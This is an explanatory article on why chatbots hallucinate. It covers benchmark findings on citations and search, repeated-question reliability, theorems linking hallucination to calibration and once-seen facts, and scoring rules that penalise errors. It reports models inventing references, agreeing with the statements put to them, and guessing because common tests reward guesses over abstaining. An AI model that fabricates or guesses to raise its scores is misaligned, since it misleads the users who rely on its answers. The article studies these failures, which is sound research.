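Search helped a great deal with research and medicine, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

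Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The automatic judge agreed with them on 97% of references and 88% of content verdicts, while the students agreed with each other on about 93% of both. Judging errors of that size can't explain a fall from 84% to 30%, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two models a few points apart.

The standard is also strict. A true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, and Fan and colleagues deliberately chose subjects where obscure details matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models since the test.

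### Why search repairs references more than content

Search nearly solves the problem for short questions with one definite answer. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

Long answers with citations are another matter. For research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference failed and how often the content failed. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source which didn't support them:

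| Model | Reference fails | Real reference, unsupported content | Claim passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed more than three quarters of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely changed the amount of unsupported content. For Opus 4.5, it removed about four fifths of the bad references and half of the unsupported content.

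A model can cite a real paper by copying the title and link from a search result. To describe the paper's findings, it needs the right passage, but many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model that can't open the paper has only the title, perhaps a snippet, and whatever it retained from training, so it can easily give a correct citation followed by a finding that isn't in the paper.

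Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often found research papers. They think this probably explains why the two models' content failures differ. If so, part of Claude's advantage comes from choosing sources that are easier to read rather than from reading sources better.

Search therefore leaves the errors that users find harder to spot. Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI models, came to a similar conclusion about news after asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Nearly 36% of answers about elections, and almost 52% of Grok's, had at least one error.

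Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the share across all subjects was about 30%. This rate is per answer, so it can't be compared directly with HalluHard's rates, which are per claim. Forum AI used its own AI judges, which matched the consensus of its experts 86% of the time. Anthropic responded that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

### Longer reasoning and longer conversations

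Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users or developers can often set how much. Fan and colleagues varied this setting on the legal questions. GPT-5.2's claims failed 46.4% of the time without reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The rate for Opus 4.5 barely changed, at 46.2% on low, 44.7% on medium and 44.8% on high.

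Switching reasoning on helped GPT-5.2 a lot, but adding more of it helped much less predictably. One reason may be that models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, and each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references without reasoning and 920 at the high setting. Reasoning didn't help DeepSeek's V3.2, which had an average rate of 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it.

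On the questions that required citations, chatbots made errors more often as conversations grew longer. A chatbot receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. Errors became less common in longer programming conversations, which tended to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing a single function, giving the chatbot fewer opportunities to make things up.

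### Questions that ordinary users ask

In a study published in *BMJ Open*, researchers put 50 health questions to five chatbots. LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information, study says* reports that they judged half of the answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic. Grok had the highest share, at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. Their citations were often incomplete or fabricated.

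"Problematic" answers include incomplete ones as well as false ones. Some of the questions were also loaded. "Which alternative therapies are better than chemotherapy to treat cancer?" assumes that some are, and a chatbot that accepts the premise misleads the user. LBC names the chatbots but not the versions behind them, so readers can't tell which models the percentages describe or whether those models are current.

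Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes the results as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the sensitive political questions. But some answers presented old figures as current, or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

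TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, identifies the five chatbots only by brand, as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Among the errors it reports, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Several chatbots gave that year on some days and 2022 on others.

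When asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact's checkers worked out that it had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. By the distinctions in the previous section, this is a reasoning slip and the answer about the prime minister is an outdated fact, so neither is a hallucination in the narrow sense. Users get both kinds of wrong answer in the same confident tone, which Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, considers the real problem.

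Full Fact asked only 22 questions, too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong in general. Because it repeated the questions, it caught errors that a single test could have missed. Publishing a correction doesn't reliably help. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its corrections.

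The Open Data Institute tested 11 models using more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs that it generated from the British government's website. It found that small, open models could perform as well as large commercial ones. It also warned of high variance and "long tails", meaning that a model with a good average can still give some very bad answers.

### The same question asked ten times

Reliability means being right every time someone asks the same question. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and three colleagues measured it with 719 hypotheses from business research papers. They asked ChatGPT whether research supported each one, yes or no, and repeated the identical prompt ten times. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* gives the results for two versions:

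| | ChatGPT-3.5, mid-2024 | GPT-5 mini, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right per attempt | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right on all ten attempts | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Right on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Cicek stresses the inconsistency, and there was some. In several cases the chatbot answered "true" five times and "false" five times. But the figures also show how little of the error was random. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the chatbot answers question $i$ correctly on any one attempt, with attempts independent of each other. Then:

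$$\text{Accuracy per attempt} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Reliability over ten attempts} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{10}$$

GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9% of the questions. If it had an 80% chance of being right on each try at every question, that figure would be $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If it always got the same 80% of the questions right and the other 20% wrong, the figure would be 80%. The actual result is much nearer the second case, which means the chatbot mostly repeats the same mistakes.

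The chatbot's overall accuracy was 80%. The 72.9% of questions that it always got right account for 72.9 percentage points of that, which leaves 7.1 points for the other 27.1% of questions. It therefore answered those correctly about 26% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

Repeating a question is therefore a weak check. It reveals answers that change, but a user who gets the same wrong answer three times will probably become more confident in it.

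Many of the repeated errors seem to come from the chatbot's tendency to agree with the statement it is given. GPT-5 mini recognized only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses. If that percentage counts single attempts, as the 80% overall accuracy does, then at most about 24% of the hypotheses were unsupported. With a larger share, overall accuracy would have been below 80% even if GPT-5 mini had judged all the others correctly. A program that always answered "yes" would then have had an accuracy and a reliability of at least about 76%, and GPT-5 mini's reliability was lower than that.

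That makes 80% much less impressive than it sounds. The best current models may do better, since GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, though Cicek says that similar checks on other AI platforms gave comparable patterns. The answer key may also be wrong in places, because a hypothesis that one published study supported may still be false.

### Whether newer chatbots decline more often

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, with and without training to follow instructions. The early models often avoided answering. The larger and more heavily trained models avoided fewer questions but often gave plausible wrong answers instead, including on hard questions where people checking the answers frequently missed the errors. The models tested date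 from 2023 or earlier, so the result describes older models rather than current ones.

For a while the trend continued. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests chatbots with false claims from the news. In its 2024 audit the chatbots sometimes declined to answer, but in 2025 they answered every prompt, and 35% of the answers were wrong. When AA-Omniscience launched that November, all but one of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, even though the prompt told them to abstain if they weren't confident.

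The effect of model size is less simple than the 2024 paper's title suggests. On HalluHard, larger models in the same family did better. The average hallucination rate was 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 65.6% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. On AA-Omniscience, however, Haiku 4.5 answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, compared with 31% for the larger Opus 4.1, although Haiku answered only 16% correctly. Haiku could decline to answer on that test. HalluHard requires detailed answers with citations and counts only the claims a model makes, so declining gets no credit.

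Fan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented and to give a false answer when it was real. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without it, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with reasoning.

The newest models differ widely in how often they give a full answer. On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 declined or partially answered about 10% of the questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 37%. Both are among the three highest-scoring models on the test, so capable chatbots no longer all answer nearly every question.

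## Why imitating text produces false statements

The reply "I don't know" is unlike most of the text a chatbot learned to imitate. People who write about someone's birthday usually give the date, and people who don't know it seldom write about it. A base model that imitates this text well will therefore give dates, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned this kind of observation into a theorem. One of their examples is a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction, but if a model uses exactly the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind from scratch, nearly all of them will be false. A model can therefore predict text very well and still be an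 unreliable source of facts.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the theorem to questions and to training text that contains abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Both papers also make a separate claim that common tests reward guessing.

### The premises

The argument starts from four premises:

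1. The training text contains no false statements.
2. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen one can't work it out from the others.
3. Each of these facts has many plausible but false alternatives.
4. After pretraining, the model is calibrated with respect to its training text. If the statements it rates as likely make up 60% of what it generates, they also make up about 60% of the text.

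It follows that the base model generates falsehoods, at a rate that depends on how badly it separates true statements from false ones.

### From generating to judging

The proof links writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|V|$ and $|E|$ members. The training text is a sample from a distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The base model's distribution is $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $E$.

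Now imagine a true-or-false test. Half of the test statements come from $p$, so they are valid, and the other half are a random selection from $E$. The model doesn't answer in words. It counts as judging a statement $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, and as judging it an error otherwise. The share of test statements it misjudges is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

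$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $A$ is the set of statements that the model classifies as valid. The miscalibration $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model generates statements from $A$ and how often they occur in the training distribution.

The model can misjudge in two ways, and each one implies errors in what it writes:

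- **It accepts a falsehood.** Any one falsehood makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The model accepts it only if it generates it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.
- **It rejects truths.** Suppose the rejected truths make up a share $q$ of the training distribution, and so $q/2$ of the test. Because of calibration, the model must itself generate low-rated statements at least $q - \delta$ of the time. Each of these has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and at most $|V|$ of them are true, so truths can account for no more than $|V|/|E|$. The rest, at least $q - \delta - |V|/|E|$, is false.

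Adding the two cases gives the bound.

As an example, take 1,000 people whose birthdays a model has never seen. Each has one true date and 364 false ones, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Suppose the training distribution always gives a date. Then $|V|/|E|$ is 2,000/364,000, or about 0.5%, and three possible models compare as follows:

| Model | $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ | $\delta$ | Errors the bound guarantees | Actual errors |
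|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers evenly over all dates | 100% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Picks one date per person and always gives it | 100% | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Always replies "I don't know" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the model that spreads its answers evenly, the bound is almost exact. The model that always abstains judges just as badly but makes no errors. It avoids them because it is badly calibrated and never gives the dates that the text would give. The bound therefore guarantees errors only for models that imitate their text faithfully.

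### Facts that appear only once

To turn this into a number, we need to know how much of the world a model has never seen. Nobody can count that directly, but we can estimate it with a method that Kalai and colleagues credit to Alan Turing. If we remove one randomly chosen mention of a birthday from the training text, the chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday is the share of birthday mentions that were the only one for their person. A new mention found after training is nearly the same as the removed one, so this share estimates how often the next mention will state a fact the model has not seen.

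Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let the singleton rate $\mathrm{sr}$ be the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. The set $E_c$ contains the wrong answers to question $c$. For facts whose answers are random and independent of each other, any training method satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

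The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the proof. An unseen birthday has no influence on training, so the date can be treated as if it were picked after training ended. The model's judgment on such a birthday is therefore right half the time on average, whatever the model learned. The factor of 2 in the general bound turns that half into the full share of unseen facts.

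*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That figure leaves out the correction terms. With 364 wrong dates, the first correction is about 0.5 points, and the second depends on the amount of data. The supplement also describes a calibrated model that does nearly as well as the bound allows. It memorizes every birthday it sees and picks dates at random for everyone else. For a perfectly calibrated model, the numbers are:

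| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate | Error rate of the memorizing model, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 20.0% |

So 20% is a good approximation for a large corpus, but it isn't a strict minimum.

The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If 20 people have their birthdays mentioned once and 80 have theirs mentioned ten times each, the people mentioned once account for 20 of 820 mentions, so the rate is 2.4%. The theorem also assumes that questions about each person are as common as mentions of that person in the training text, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect more errors.

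The memorizing model correctly recalls every birthday that appears once in its training data. The errors the theorem predicts concern people who don't appear in the data, and the birthdays that appear once only indicate how many such people there are. A real model can do worse, because it may not retain a date that appeared only once.

### How well the premises hold

The argument assumes error-free training text to show that cleaning the data wouldn't be enough to prevent false statements. Real training text does contain errors. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, cite studies in which 2–3% of the factual claims in common web collections were demonstrably false. These errors don't weaken the argument, because a model that imitates false text should make more errors.

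Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't be enough either. A calibrated model learns how often such answers appear in the text, but not when it should give one itself. If 30% of the birthdays in the text were listed as "date unknown", the memorizing model would give that answer for 30% of unseen birthdays and invent a date for the other 70%.

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only through repetition. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* was published in 1977. Other facts follow a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Many facts fall between these two cases. For example, a person's name is a clue to where they were born, so a model can do better than the random guessing that the theorem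 assumes.

The once-seen result doesn't explain invented references well. Authors publicize their work, so most titles appear many times, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for published titles should therefore be low, yet fake references became one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

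They explain miscounted letters in the same way. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. A language model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and found the one D.

The general bound also covers errors of this kind, because it applies to any cause of misjudgment. For the same reason, it can't predict which questions a model will get wrong. The once-seen result predicts this only for facts without a pattern.

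Kalai and Vempala doubt that a larger corpus would solve the problem by repeating more facts. In many natural collections, a roughly constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, and developers remove duplicate documents from training text. However, according to *Innovation*, one version of the bound in the 2024 paper has an error term that grows with the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing. Removing that dependence requires a further assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the unseen facts.

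**Many false alternatives.** This premise holds for dates, names and numbers but fails for yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. For these, $|V|/|E|$ is at least 1, so the general bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions. They illustrate it with an old type of model that uses only the previous two words. After "was completely out of", it can't distinguish contexts that call for "her mind" from those that call for "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when both are equally common.

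**Calibration after pretraining.** Suppose a base model gives too much probability to the statements it rates highly. Scaling them all down by the same factor would then lower the pretraining loss, so training still has something to gain. If $\mathcal L(\hat p_s)$ is the loss after multiplying those probabilities by $s$ and rescaling the total to 1, then

$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\mathcal L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

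At a minimum of the loss, this derivative and $\delta$ are both zero. The argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and training comes close to a minimum. Even a poor model can have $\delta = 0$, for example one that gives every statement the same probability.

The main evidence from a large commercial model is old and indirect. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match became worse after reinforcement learning. The tests used multiple-choice questions, whereas the theorem concerns statements a model generates freely.

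Miao and Kearns tested the relationship more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They examined how hallucination varies with miscalibration and with the share of facts seen once, which they call monofacts. The three were related, but the size of each effect depended so much on the type of model, its capacity and the data that they decided against estimating a precise formula. When they deliberately made models miscalibrated, by concentrating probability on facts the models had learned well, hallucination fell, as the theorem would suggest. This result suggests that a developer may have to accept less accurate imitation to get fewer false statements.

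### Whether every chatbot must hallucinate

The theorems show that a base model must make errors if it fits its training text well and can't separate some truths from falsehoods, but they don't show that every chatbot must. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their 2024 result that way, although their title suggests it. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that training a base model further could in principle eliminate hallucination.

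*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that hallucination is inevitable in a much stronger sense, for any language model that a computer can run, whatever its design or training data. The paper defines a "ground truth" as a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every input. By its definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

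Their proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some class as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. They then define the correct answer to $s_0$ as something other than what $h_0$ answers, the correct answer to $s_1$ as something other than what $h_1$ answers, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. To make each model wrong infinitely often, they define the correct answer to $s_i$ as one that none of the models $h_0$ to $h_i$ gives. Model $h_5$, for example, fails on $s_5$ and every later question.

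The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models on the list. It shows that for any model there is some set of correct answers that the model fails to reproduce, but it doesn't show that a model must be wrong about birthdays or case law. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it. The result does apply to a model that has to answer every computable question, but chatbots have a far easier task.

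Failing on infinitely many questions can also be harmless in practice. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many, but almost no user would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that hallucinations are inevitable but disputes that this matters.

Mohsin and colleagues repeat the diagonal argument and conclude that hallucination-free language models are "mathematically impossible". Their printed proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a slip. They pick the model to contradict on question $k$ by taking the remainder of $k$ divided by $k+1$, which is always $k$, so they contradict each model only once. The conclusion still holds because the construction by Xu and colleagues works.

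Mohsin and colleagues also use the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no algorithm answers it correctly for all programs. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could list those exceptions with the right answers and use the model for everything else. This combination would solve the halting problem, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

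This proof requires the model to answer either "halts" or "doesn't halt". Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the model could refuse, but say that refusing "reveals incompleteness". They are right, but a refusal isn't a false statement. In Xu and colleagues' framework, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it differs from the one correct output, although it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense of the word.

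*Why Language Models Hallucinate* illustrates the reply with a program that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It could answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold, do sums such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The program would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor chatbot, so the dispute is about how much a model must leave unanswered to avoid errors. The paper also cites work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who show that for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

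The abstention reply is the stronger argument, because the impossibility proofs apply to chatbots only if abstention is ruled out. But the database program can decline the right questions because its look-up fails when the answer is missing. A neural network has no such look-up, and the reply does not guarantee that a general chatbot can reliably recognize gaps in its knowledge.

### Imitation in fine-tuning

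A base model learns to give answers it can't support because its training text is full of answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach the same habit again. OpenAI mentioned this problem in its launch announcement for ChatGPT, and John Schulman developed the argument in a 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley. He pictured a pretrained model as containing a network of facts, each with some degree of confidence, and argued that fine-tuning on a fairly small set of examples mostly teaches the model how to turn those facts into answers.

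If an example answer contains a fact that is stored in the network, the model learns to look it up and state it. If the fact isn't stored there, as in the earlier example of the village church, the model can reduce its loss only by producing an answer of the right form without support, so it learns to invent. If the example answer is "I don't know" when the fact is stored, the model learns to withhold facts it could have stated.

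If this argument is right, fine-tuning on true but unfamiliar facts should produce errors on other questions. Two studies from 2024 tested this prediction on models that are now old, so their results may not apply to current models.

In *Does fine-tuning LLMs on new knowledge encourage hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues trained a model to answer factual questions without consulting any source, varying the share of training examples whose answers the model didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar examples more slowly than the familiar ones, and it hallucinated more as it eventually learned them. According to the summary in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hallucination falls at first and rises later in training. This fits Schulman's account, since the model would first learn the form of the task from familiar examples and only later learn to produce unsupported answers.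 It also means that a developer can limit this increase by stopping training early.

In *Unfamiliar finetuning examples control how language models hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues found that models tended to answer unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that had accompanied unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning. When that answer was "I don't know", the models were more likely to say it on new questions they couldn't answer. Imitation is therefore only part of the problem. A developer who finds out what a model doesn't know can use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to abstain.

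### Teaching the missing facts instead

A newer approach is to teach the model the facts it lacks before it becomes a chatbot. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, attribute many errors to some facts appearing much less often than others, rather than being absent altogether. Suppose a corpus mentions that Brand A's shoes are red 1,000 times as often as it mentions that Brand B's shoes are blue. A model may learn to follow "shoes are" with "red", whatever the brand. It would then give a higher probability to Brand B's shoes being red than to their being blue, even though its training data included the correct color.

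For each kind of question, Liu and colleagues collected the 20 wrong answers that a base model most often favored. They then made preference pairs, with the true answer as the preferred one and a popular wrong answer as the rejected one, and trained the base model on them with DPO. At the same time, they trained it to predict the true answers in the ordinary way. These are the shares of correct answers on PopQA, a set of questions that are mostly about little-known subjects:

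| Training added to the base model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Imitation of true answers only | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% |

DPO alone made all three models worse, although the true answer was the preferred one in every pair. The DPO loss depends only on how the probability of the true answer changes relative to that of the false one. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the popular falsehood less likely, without raising a true answer that starts with a tiny probability. Other wrong answers can then take the falsehood's place. Ordinary imitation raises the probability of the true answer directly, and it accounts for most of the gain in the two Qwen models. Its failure with Llama3-8B is harder to explain, but Liu and colleagues used the same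 training settings for all methods, and these may not have suited that model.

These gains probably overstate the benefit for users who ask new questions. Liu and colleagues trained and tested the models on PopQA, and their main text describes no separate set of test questions. The results show that the method can teach a model particular facts, but not that it makes the model more reliable about facts it wasn't taught.

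They also don't settle how much the base models knew beforehand. Qwen3-4B gave the right answer to 13.1% of the questions, but the right answer was among its 50 most likely candidates for 31.6%. Liu and colleagues take such cases as signs of hidden knowledge. Their example is a question about what Yungay, a town in Peru, is the capital of. The correct answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th, with a probability of about $5.6 \times 10^{-33}$. A model could produce that answer by adding "Province" to the name in the question, so the example is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

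They also argue that models should learn facts before chatbot training, because new knowledge is harder to add afterwards. Their own comparison shows only a small difference. On PopQA, the method raised the score of the base version of Qwen3-4B by 24.6 points and that of the version already trained to follow instructions by 22.5.

The side effects were moderate. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 83.6 to 81.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its score on the harder MATH set rose from 14.5 to 17.2. With SFT instead, the GSM8K score fell to 0.5. A drop that large may mean that the model had learned to answer everything with a short name, not that it had lost the ability to do arithmetic.

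Liu and colleagues think that teaching a model to say "I don't know" conceals hallucinations rather than curing them. But Qwen3-14B, the largest model they trained, still got 37% of the PopQA questions wrong after their method had taught it the answers. Saying "I don't know" to those questions would have served users better than giving a wrong answer.

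## Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Telling a chatbot to answer only if it knows doesn't always stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and three co-authors gave a leading open model this instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

The model should have abstained, either by declining to answer or by saying "I don't know". Imitation explains why a base model invents dates, but chatbots go through a lot of further training, some of which could teach them to abstain. Kalai argues that this hasn't worked better because developers judge their models by tests in which a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

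*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates two kinds of questions on which a model should abstain, those it would probably get wrong and those no one should answer as asked, such as why John Major fell into a pond in 1992. A measure of the model's confidence in its answer identifies right answers, but it barely distinguishes wrong answers from questions that have no answer. The scoring rules and training methods below mostly deal with questions that have an answer.

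### Why a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining earns zero. On any question, an answer has a positive expected score if the model assigns it some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

The usual remedy is to deduct points for errors. The tester chooses a confidence threshold $t$, at least 0 and below 1, and scores each reply as follows:

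$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains} \\ -\dfrac{t}{1-t} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A model that is 30% sure should therefore guess when errors are free, but not at $t = 0.5$, where a wrong answer costs 1 point, or at $t = 0.75$, where it costs 3:

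| Chance of being right | $t = 0$ | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

A tester can get the same decisions without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

AA-Omniscience's net score follows this rule with $t = 0.5$. Other uses call for different thresholds because some errors do more harm than others. As Kalai and colleagues point out, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit.

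### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's blog post, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, shows how much accuracy can hide. It compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Net score at $t = 0.5$ | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 1/25 of a point per wrong answer would make the two models tie, and any larger penalty would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But gpt-5-thinking-mini's net score is still negative, so a program that always abstained would score higher than both.

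The table doesn't show whether o4-mini knows more or just guesses more. Kalai and colleagues tested this by running GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA twice, once as usual and once with an instruction never to abstain:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
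| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing. The experiment also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. The instruction to guess made it answer about another 62% of the questions, which raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. It was right on only about 9% of the additional questions, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer.

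### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open-rubric" tests, which include the scoring rule in each question. For $t = 0.75$, each question includes an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 75% likely to be right. Students similarly adjust their guessing when they know how an exam scores wrong answers. If the rule isn't stated, the model has to guess the penalty for an error, and a cautious model may score lower than a reckless one only because its answers suit a different rule.

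To see how such tests might change a developer's choices, they tried a simple method for reducing hallucinations on four models. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell below shows results on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions without and then with this check:

| Model | Right, no rule stated | Wrong, no rule stated | Right, told never to abstain | Net score, told $t = 0.5$ |
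|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
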